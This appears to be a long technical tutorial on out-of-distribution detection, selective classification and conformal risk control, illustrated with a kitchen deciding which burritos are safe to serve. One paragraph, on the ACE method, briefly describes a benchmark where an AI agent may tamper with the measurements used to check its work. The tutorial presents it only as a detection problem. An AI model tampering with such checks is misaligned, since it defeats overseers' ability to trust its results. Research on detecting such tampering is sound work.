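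Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Most methods for detecting them compute a familiarity score and abstain when it falls below a threshold. One measure of a score's quality is its AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. Another measure is the false-acceptance rate at 95% recall, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs the classifier accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

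### Output confidence

The simplest familiarity score is the classifier's own confidence, which is the probability it gives its top label:

s(x) = max over c of p(c | x)

This method needs no data beyond the training set. Variants use the spread of the probabilities over all labels, or the raw scores from which those probabilities are computed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods measure how unsure a classifier is between the labels it has learned, not whether the input is unfamiliar.

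Their experiments show that networks can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, contain objects from several classes. Networks are unsure how to label these photographs, and confidence scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks, confidence-based scores had an average false-acceptance rate of over 60%.

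Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At 95% recall, it accepted more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other datasets. But one of these datasets has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its inputs may be reasonable.

### Distance in feature space

A detector can instead use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before its output. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features are from the average features of the nearest class:

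s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the features of x, μ_c is the average features of class c, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With one feature, the score is the number of standard deviations between x and the class average, squared and then negated. The five safe burritos average 68.6 °C with a standard deviation of about 4 °C, so the charred one is 58 standard deviations away and the kitchen would withhold it.

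This score also needs only the labelled training set, but it depends on what the features represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, and their features overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. A network trained to tell fresh burritos from stale ones might similarly give a burrito containing detergent the features of a fresh one.

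Even when some features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, the other features can obscure the difference. On several ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues raised the detection AUROC by more than ten points on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated the new images from the familiar ones. But choosing these directions requires examples of the new images, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

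Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use a relative distance called a trust score. It is the distance to the nearest example of any other class divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class, usually after discarding the most isolated examples. Measured by temperature alone, a burrito at 70 °C is one degree from the nearest safe example and 15 from the nearest unsafe one, so its score is 15. The charred burrito is 226 degrees from the nearest safe example and 245 from the nearest unsafe one, so its score is only 1.08, even though the network is nearly certain that it is safe.

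The trust score worked better than the classifier's confidence with a small or moderate number of features, but Jiang and colleagues found high-dimensional feature spaces more challenging. One term in their error bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of features. Halving that term takes 16 times as many examples with two features and about 10^60 times as many with a hundred. It takes far fewer if the examples lie near a low-dimensional surface.

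### Density models

A density model estimates how probable each input is under the distribution of familiar ones, and the kitchen would accept a burrito only if its estimated density was high. Training the model requires examples but no labels. Le Lan and Dinh showed that ranking inputs by density depends on how the inputs are represented. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which density models assigned higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

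This can happen because density is highest at the centre of a distribution, where there may be almost no examples. Suppose safe burritos have a hundred independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A burrito with every feature at its mean has the highest density, but a typical safe burrito is about ten units away from that point. Suppose a factory makes imitations with the same means but half the standard deviation. Even a perfect model of safe burritos gives a typical imitation a density about 2 × 10^16 times that of a typical safe burrito. Foreign images that vary less than the familiar ones could receive higher densities for the same reason.

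A more general problem is that deciding whether an input is unfamiliar requires the ratio of its density among unfamiliar inputs to its density among familiar ones, and a density model estimates only the density among familiar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A correct model of the familiar inputs ranks all inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they are, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. Detection with real ImageNet features also improved steadily as the researchers made their density model fit the familiar data worse.

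### Training on known outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a set of inputs that belong to none of its classes. The training loss has two parts:

loss = (error on familiar examples) + α·(error on outliers)

The target for an outlier is an equal probability for every label, and α sets how much weight the outliers get. The familiarity score is again the classifier's confidence. The method needs a large and diverse set of outliers, and *AP-OOD* (2026) gives C4, a collection of web text, as an example for language models. The paper also argues that a detector should work with however many outliers are available.

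The main weakness is that the classifier may not learn to exclude other kinds of outliers. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but often not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. As with the cook's "doubtful" label, examples of burritos with bleach might help the kitchen detect detergent but not bacterial toxins.

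Outlier exposure can also make a classifier too cautious. When Li and colleagues applied it to a network trained on small photographs, it improved detection of new classes on most datasets but not on handwritten digits. It also cut the network's accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes.

### Ordinary ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its familiarity score is usually how well the networks agree, or the confidence of their averaged prediction. An ensemble takes several times as much computation as a single network but no extra data. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that on familiar, unlabelled inputs, two networks disagree with each other nearly as often as each gives the wrong label. The kitchen could therefore estimate its classifier's error rate on ordinary burritos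 without labelling them.

Far from the training data, the disagreement among an ensemble's networks can be much smaller than their error, because the networks all extend their outermost formulas in similar directions. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble to predict a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, then tested it at distances outside the training range. The average error was 2.42, and the disagreement was 9% of that.

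More training data may make ensembles worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. As the data grow, fewer settings of a network's parameters fit them well, so the ensemble's members become more alike. Li and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment that approximated an ensemble by varying only a network's last layer. With unlimited familiar data, the members would make the same predictions on all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

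### Ensembles trained to disagree

Networks trained on the earlier set, where fresh burritos always came in foil and stale ones in paper, may all learn to sort by wrapping because that rule is simpler. If the kitchen also has unlabelled burritos, including some fresh ones in paper or stale ones in foil, it can use them to look for a second rule.

*Agree to Disagree* introduced a method called D-BAT, which trains networks to agree on the training data and disagree on other data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a similar one, DivDis. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, point out that D-BAT works best if the two rules disagree on all the unlabelled inputs, and DivDis if they disagree on about half. Their own method, ACE, lets the designer set a minimum for this share:

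1. Train two classifiers to label all the training examples correctly.
2. Among the unlabelled inputs, find those that the first classifier is most likely to accept and the second to reject, and those for which the reverse is most likely.
3. Train the classifiers to disagree more confidently on these inputs while still fitting the training examples, then return to step 2.

With 1,000 unlabelled burritos and a minimum of 10%, ACE selects 50 burritos for each direction of disagreement. Ideally, one classifier learns to sort by freshness and the other by wrapping. The kitchen can then label a few burritos to find out which classifier is right, or accept only burritos that both classifiers accept. The second option resembles unanimous prediction, but uses two very different hypotheses instead of the whole class.

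Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on Waterbirds, a set of images in which land birds and water birds mostly appear against matching backgrounds. With a minimum of 50%, one classifier identified 92.8% of the birds and the other 90.7% of the backgrounds, although training included no background labels. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ACE's accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. But ACE's accuracy depended heavily on the chosen minimum, and was only 53.9% with a minimum of 10%.

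They also tested ACE on a problem closer to the kitchen example, in which an AI agent may tamper with the measurements used to check its work. In one task, a diamond that appears to be in a vault may not be there. The classifier for real success should reject every case on which the two classifiers disagree. On this task, ACE's AUROC was within one percentage point of the best method's, even though that method could compare individual measurements and ACE could not.

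However, ACE's classifiers can satisfy the training objective by disagreeing about something irrelevant. One might sort burritos by freshness and another by tortilla colour, with neither detecting poison. If the unlabelled data contained no poisoned burritos, learning a rule about poison would not help the classifiers meet the objective. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate unlabelled set, but its method still needs examples on which models usefully disagree. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that the best learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data, and that using the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Adding more hypotheses did not solve this.

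Classifiers that detect unfamiliar inputs by disagreeing on them should still agree on familiar ones. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) trains each network to give the unlabelled inputs a different label from the other networks, but limits the training so that familiar inputs among them keep their correct labels. The networks then disagree mainly on the unfamiliar inputs.

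### New kinds and unusual instances

In a semantic shift, an input belongs to a new class, such as a dog shown to a network trained on cats and trucks. An unusual example of a known class, such as a blurred cat, is a covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts inputs with only a covariate shift as in-distribution, because the classifier should still be able to label them. *ClusterMine* (2025) also argues that an ideal detector would ignore covariate shifts, but cites evidence that existing detectors are susceptible to them.

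A kitchen that uses a conservative classifier should withhold a charred burrito, even though it is an unusual example of a known class and not a new kind of object. If the classifier also rejects a safe burrito with an odd shape, a benchmark for semantic shifts would count that as an error, but for the kitchen it only reduces recall somewhat.

New kinds of input are much harder to detect when they look like familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers trained on a single domain. One detector wrongly accepted 1.09% of inputs from other domains, but 81.21% of inputs from new classes in the same domain. Similarly, a kitchen's classifier would easily reject a shoe but might well accept a burrito with an unfamiliar contaminant.

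Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, re-examined 2,597 of the 50,000 images used to test ImageNet classifiers, which earlier annotators could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two people examined each image, using a language model's description, reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 655 images that clearly belonged to some other class, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

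The researchers then applied 21 detectors to each of eight image classifiers. These are the results for the most accurate classifier, with the best detector for each dataset:

| Unfamiliar images | Number | False-acceptance rate at 95% recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

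No combination of classifier and detector had a rate below 64.4% on the new dataset. The dataset's small size adds less than four percentage points of uncertainty. Its images are harder than a random sample of new kinds would be, because they had already misled the people who built ImageNet. But a system that searches for inputs its classifier accepts would also tend to find hard cases.

More accurate classifiers are not always better at detecting new kinds of input. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network architecture, each trained differently, using 21 detectors and eight datasets. Among the most accurate versions, advanced methods of altering the training images and regularising the network made detection worse.

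Some poor results come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one that counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911. *ClusterMine* cites an estimate that almost 60% of Places, another common benchmark, overlaps in content with ImageNet.

### Can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

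A detector trained only on familiar inputs relies on assumptions about where unfamiliar ones will be. If it accepts a region that contains no training examples, all the unfamiliar inputs might lie there, but rejecting every such region means rejecting new inputs of the familiar kind.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves several impossibility theorems and gives conditions that must hold for a detector to be learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that no method works in every case, but gets more positive results by letting the number of examples needed depend on the case. Suppose safe burritos have an acidity between two unknown limits and contaminated ones are always outside them. If contaminated burritos can be arbitrarily close to the limits, no fixed number of safe examples is enough for every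 contaminant, but some finite number is enough for any particular contaminant that stays some distance from the limits. This weaker kind of learning is sometimes impossible even when no familiar input is identical to an unfamiliar one.

Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers trained on familiar classes to detect new classes is "fundamentally flawed". Larger networks reduce the errors only slowly. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and new images fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

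The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues partly answer this criticism. They tested vision-language models, which compare an image with written labels, and scored each image by how much of its similarity fell on the known class names:

s(x) = (similarity to known names) / (similarity to known names + similarity to other names)

The average false-acceptance rate over eight models was 74.6% when the other names came from a general dictionary, 58.6% when a language model had suggested 20 close relatives of each known class, and 13.8% when the list consisted of the correct names of the unfamiliar images. The best model reached 6.0% with the correct names. So the features contained most of the information needed to separate the images, but the detector needed the correct names to use it. In the kitchen example, the trainers would have to list the poisons in advance, although a language model could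 probably suggest many that they would miss.

Li and colleagues object that using distance scores means asking the "wrong question", because the scores detect atypical features and not membership in a different distribution. Another reply is that this may be the right question for a conservative concept, since the aim in the kitchen is to withhold atypical burritos, whichever distribution they come from. Distance scores still don't help with a poisoned burrito whose features look typical.

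Rocha and colleagues have a different objection to any score added to a trained network. Whether the training data determine an answer depends on the hypothesis class, as in unanimous prediction, and distance and disagreement don't measure this. They therefore argue that abstention must come from a model that commits to an exact hypothesis.

In one experiment, models learned to predict sin(r²) from 1,200 points at distances r between 1 and 2.2 from a centre, and were tested on points at distances between 2.2 and 4. A search through possible formulas found the exact rule, while an ensemble of six networks made large errors throughout the test range. Because the sine function repeats, 56.3% of the test points fell in parts of its cycle that the training data covered. These points were farther from the training data on average than the other test points (1.16 compared with 0.82), and the ensemble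 disagreed about them more. A detector using either distance or disagreement would therefore tend to abstain on the wrong points, those whose answers could be worked out from the training data.

This shows that inputs far from the training data can still be answerable. Abstaining on them is a mistake, but it only lowers coverage. The ensemble's confident errors are more serious.

The proposed alternative also depends on having the right hypothesis class. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine function from the search, the best remaining formula still clearly beat its rivals, and only its poor fit to the training data showed that it was wrong. A poor fit would be harder to notice with the noisy labels of a real kitchen. Rocha and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that abstains whenever it lacks a premise will miss cases that a network could have answered by interpolation. For now,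 scores added to a network remain useful for detecting obviously foreign inputs, as the 1.2% rate on plants shows, but they protect much less well against subtle ones.

### Language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, asking for missing information or pointing out a false premise. For instance, if someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, the model can ask for the dog's weight. The question is incomplete but not especially atypical, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs might not flag it.

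*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, and others lacked context, rested on a false premise or concerned events after the model's training. Another language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a sample labelled by people. The share of these questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all in one dataset to almost none in a medical one. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention.

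Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions, where they often invented the information missing from the question. Their reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training favour definite answers. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe current ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models often fail to abstain, even though they have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable.

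Developers can also train a model to abstain, but it is easy to misjudge what this achieves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5% about which it was most confident. They therefore compare methods at the same coverage c, and split the error rate among answered questions into parts:

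error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c)·D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention. A is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, including 24 that it had gotten wrong. It answers the other 70 with 16 errors, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects four of those errors, the rate drops to 17%, although the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

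Zhang and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the benefit of abstention training. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. A leading method, TruthRL, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives no reward for abstaining. On average, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% when the original model abstained using a separate confidence score, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. TruthRL's advantage came from its value of A, which averaged 5.1 percentage points.

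They then trained the models only to answer correctly, and afterwards fitted a small classifier to the models' internal activations to estimate whether each answer was right. At matched coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods. The advantage over TruthRL is modest, with lower error in 17 of 27 comparisons, but the designer can also change the coverage without retraining. The small classifier had to be fitted after accuracy training because that training often made the models' own confidence less informative. Learning the task first and applying caution later also worked better in the earlier X-ray experiments.

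A similar classifier can decide to abstain before the model has finished its answer. The method in *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a correct final answer after each token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the model when that chance falls below a threshold. On hard mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 answered 16% correctly without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. Out of 100 problems, it therefore gave about six correct answers and four wrong ones, instead of 16 correct and 84 wrong.

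## Setting the threshold between false acceptances and coverage

Whether the mathematics model in the last example should abstain on most problems depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that serving an unsafe burrito costs the kitchen 1,000 units and asking the cook costs one. If q is the probability that a burrito is unsafe, accepting it costs 1,000q on average. The kitchen should therefore accept a burrito when

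q × (cost of a false acceptance) < cost of deferring

Here the cut-off for q is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. A similar calculation gives the cut-off for binning a burrito. If throwing away a safe burrito counts as a loss of five units, the kitchen should bin a burrito without asking the cook only when q is above 80%.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, write the cut-off as a ratio that also includes the cost of a correct decision:

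cut-off = (cost of deferring − cost of a correct decision) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct decision)

If each safe burrito the kitchen accepts earns four units, its cost is −4 and the cut-off rises to 5/1,004, or about 0.5%. Modest profits can justify a much looser threshold, as long as 1,000 units accounts for the full harm of a poisoning.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the cut-off the probability is on. The kitchen can treat risks of 0.01% and 0.05% alike, but it must distinguish 0.05% from 0.5%, and neural networks' estimates are often far too inaccurate for that. If the classifier reports 0.05% for burritos whose true risk is 0.5%, the expected loss is five units for each one it accepts, compared with one unit for asking the cook. *The Data Replication Method for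 the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors.

The costs can also be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of choosing a cost for disengaging a car's autopilot. A designer can instead set a maximum error rate and accept as many items as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to a rule that accepts items whose risk is below some cut-off.

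However, the cut-offs can differ, because a limit on the average error rate lets very safe burritos offset risky ones. Suppose 900 burritos each have a risk of 0.05% and another 100 each have a risk of 0.5%. The average risk is 0.095%, so a kitchen with a maximum error rate of 0.1% can accept them all. Under Chow's rule with a cut-off of 0.1%, the kitchen would defer the riskier 100, because accepting them has an expected loss of 500 units and deferring them has a loss of 100.

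### Reading a risk–coverage curve

Selective risk is the error rate among the items on which a classifier gives a verdict:

selective risk = (share of inputs labelled wrongly) / (share of inputs labelled)

In the first section's table, the classifier labelled 75 burritos and got six wrong, so its selective risk was 8%. Three of those errors were safe burritos that it rejected. The other three were among the 60 it accepted, so 5% of its acceptances were false, and that share matters more for safety. In the examples below, the kitchen sends every burrito the classifier doesn't accept to the cook, so the two measures are the same and coverage is the share of burritos the classifier accepts.

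A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible cut-off. To draw one, the kitchen sorts a set of labelled burritos by score and counts the errors among the best 10%, the best 20% and so on. Here are some invented results for 10,000 burritos:

| Coverage | Accepted | Unsafe among them | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
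| 70% | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |

The value at 100% coverage is the risk without abstention. A useless score would give a flat curve. This kitchen can meet a 0.1% target on these burritos by accepting half of them.

As the target becomes stricter, each additional deferral prevents fewer false acceptances. Deferring the worst 1,000 burritos removes 410 unsafe ones, but deferring another 2,000 to go from 70% to 50% coverage removes only nine. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's general result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and deferrals equals the cut-off. At a cut-off of 10%, deferring another 1,000 burritos prevents about 100 false acceptances, and at 0.1% it prevents about one.

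In the last row, raising the cut-off increases selective risk from 0.1% to 0.3% because three of the five remaining unsafe burritos have some of the highest scores. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) calls this an inversion zone, a range of scores in which the classifier is more accurate than it is on everything above that range. Raising the cut-off always maintains or improves accuracy if and only if there are no such zones. With so few errors, the rise might be due to chance. If the five unsafe burritos were spread at random over the top half, at least three would land in the top 1,000 about 6% of the time.

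### A guaranteed error rate

A cut-off that meets the target on 10,000 labelled burritos may fail on new ones, especially if the kitchen chose it because it did well on those 10,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this. It starts with a trained classifier, a score, a target risk and a labelled sample that the classifier did not see in training:

1. Sort the sample by score and try a cut-off in the middle.
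2. Count the accepted items, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk. This is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n items would be only δ′.
4. If b is below the target, try a looser cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one. Repeat until the search has narrowed to a single cut-off, and report it with its bound.

With m labelled items, the search takes about log₂ m tries, and each try adds another chance of a wrong bound. To keep the overall chance below δ, the procedure sets δ′ for each try to δ divided by the number of tries. For 10,000 items, the search takes 14 tries, so 95% confidence overall requires about 99.6% confidence in each.

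Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to image classifiers at a 99.9% confidence level, and the error rate on separate images was below the bound in every test they report. The guarantee holds only if the labelled sample and the future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### The conformal alternative

Conformal methods need only exchangeability, which means that the labelled items and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. In conformal risk control, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it, the designer chooses a loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the cut-off becomes stricter. The method then picks the loosest cut-off for which

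(total loss on n labelled items + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new item. For example, the loss could be 1 for each unsafe burrito the kitchen accepts and 0 otherwise. If a cut-off produces no false acceptances among 999 labelled candidates, it meets a target of 0.1%. The guarantee is an average over possible labelled samples, so a kitchen with an unlucky sample may have a higher rate.

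This target limits false acceptances as a share of all candidates. A kitchen that accepts only 2% of candidates could meet it even if 5% of the burritos it accepts are unsafe. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows a similar problem with data on possible HIV drugs, where only 3% of the molecules were active. They used a conformal method that gives each molecule a set of possible labels, and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". When the sets had to include the true label for 90% of molecules, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. When they had to include it for 99%, over 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive. The method met its guarantee mainly by giving most molecules both labels, since a set with both labels always includes the true one.

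The false share among accepted items is harder to control because it can rise as the cut-off becomes stricter. If a kitchen accepts 100 burritos and the only unsafe one has the highest score, deferring the 50 with the lowest scores raises the false share from 1% to 2%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to such cases. For a target α, each item has a loss of

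- 0 if the classifier accepts it correctly,
- 1 if the classifier accepts it wrongly,
- α if the classifier defers it.

The average loss is at most α exactly when the false share is at most α. Angelopoulos proves that the expected loss exceeds the target by no more than β, which measures how much the results depend on any single labelled item. The designer can correct for this by estimating β through resampling the data and lowering the target by that amount. If the average loss exceeds α by β, the false share exceeds α by β divided by coverage, so the excess matters more for a classifier that accepts few items.

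In a test with 1,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected method and slightly above it with the corrected one. A correction of 0.6 percentage points is small relative to an error target of 10%, but it is six times an error target of 0.1%.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead bound the excess using the number of cut-offs the designer considers. With 100 cut-offs, the excess is at most 0.056 for 1,000 labelled items and 0.0056 for 100,000. By their formula, lowering this bound to 0.001 would take about 3.2 million items. They prove that for this way of choosing the cut-off, the excess can't in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size.

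Jin and Candès control the false share in a batch. In a simple version, the kitchen uses its labelled candidates to estimate how many unsafe burritos in today's batch score above each cut-off. It then chooses the loosest cut-off at which this estimate is no more than, say, 1% of the number it would accept. For example, if 49 of 9,999 labelled candidates are unsafe and score above a cut-off, the estimate for a batch of 1,000 is (49 + 1)/10,000 × 1,000 = 5, so the kitchen can use that cut-off only if at least 500 burritos in the batch score above it.

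*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends both kinds of guarantee to harms of different sizes. Bai and Jin recommend limiting the total when there is a fixed budget for harm, and limiting the average per accepted item when the system should accept only low-risk cases. But the second limit is an average over batches, and a batch with no accepted items counts as zero. If a kitchen accepts nothing on 99 days and one unsafe burrito on the hundredth, its average share of false acceptances is 1%, although the only burrito it served was unsafe. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) provides a certificate that also guarantees a minimum acceptance rate.

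| Method | What it limits | Assumption about future inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | False share, with a chosen confidence | Independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled sample |
| Original conformal risk control | Average number of false acceptances per candidate | Exchangeable with the labelled sample |
| Angelopoulos | False share on average, apart from a correction | Exchangeable, and no single item affects the cut-off much |
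| Jin and Candès | Average false share per batch | Exchangeable with the labelled sample |

Some conformal methods can reweight the labelled sample to allow for a known change in the inputs. None of the guarantees in the table holds when a planner searches for burritos the classifier will accept, because those burritos are not exchangeable with the sample.

### How many test items a strict target needs

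Suppose the kitchen has fixed its cut-off and tests n accepted burritos without finding an unsafe one. If the true false share were b, the chance of this result would be (1 − b)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 burritos, the bound is about 0.1%. To show that the false share is below one in a million, the kitchen would need about three million burritos without an error. One error among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the kitchen would need about 4,700 burritos in total to get back to 0.1%.

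A classifier also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its actual false share is 0.05%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without an error. At 0.01%, it has a 74% chance.

Certifying an error rate takes more examples if the same data is also used to search for the cut-off. With the 14 tries in the earlier example, certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% takes about 5,600 accepted burritos without an error instead of 3,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv required 99.9% confidence and had about 5,000 labelled images in their smaller experiments, so they could not have certified an error rate below about 0.19%, even for a perfect classifier.

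At one in a million, label errors also become a problem. A laboratory that wrongly reports poison in one of every 100,000 safe burritos would report it in about 30 of three million safe ones.

### Why the same classifier can be precise or imprecise

The share of candidates that are safe, called the base rate, strongly affects precision, as in the first section's example. Suppose a better classifier accepts 80% of safe burritos and 1% of unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it would accept:

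| Share of candidates that are safe | Safe burritos accepted | Unsafe burritos accepted | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 89.9% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 44.7% |

In terms of odds, the calculation is

(safe : unsafe among accepted) = (safe : unsafe among candidates) × (80% / 1%)

Acceptance by the classifier multiplies the odds that a burrito is safe by 80, whatever the prior odds. To keep 98.8% precision when only 1% of candidates are safe, the classifier would have to accept only about one in 10,000 unsafe burritos instead of one in 100.

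A certified false share therefore applies only to the mix of candidates in the test. For example, a classifier might have a false share of 0.1% when half the candidates are safe. If only 1% are safe, its false share rises to about 9%, even if it accepts the same proportions of safe and unsafe burritos as before. Probabilities estimated under the old mix also become wrong, so Chow's rule needs new estimates even if the costs stay the same.

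### How much coverage strict targets cost

The coverage that remains depends heavily on the task. Besides ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the share of test images on which each classifier answered:

| Images | 1% error target | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 85% | 96% | not tested |
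| CIFAR-100 | not tested | 21% | 45% | 60% |
| ImageNet | not tested | 26% | 49% | 65% |

These networks are from 2017 or earlier, and more accurate ones would keep more coverage at the same targets. But even the strictest target here is 1%, ten times the kitchen's 0.1%.

A better score can recover much of the lost coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores for small language models on multiple-choice science questions. With a score based on the average probability of the words in an answer, a model with 7 billion parameters could answer only 0.9% of the questions at an error rate of 10%. With a score based on asking the model to verify its own answer, it could answer 46.3%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same change raised coverage only from 0.2% to 9.6%. People can also help recover coverage by labelling the deferred items.

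### Who bears the cost

A single cut-off can affect some groups much more than others. Guan and colleagues tested a method that limited only the overall rate of abstention. On an abalone dataset where about 8% of the examples were positive, with a 30% limit, the method abstained on 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives. With a separate limit for each class, both rates were just under 30%.

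Abstention can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies one label. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. Abstention improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but the least accurate group benefited less or not at all. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell because the classifier's most confident answers for that group were more often wrong.

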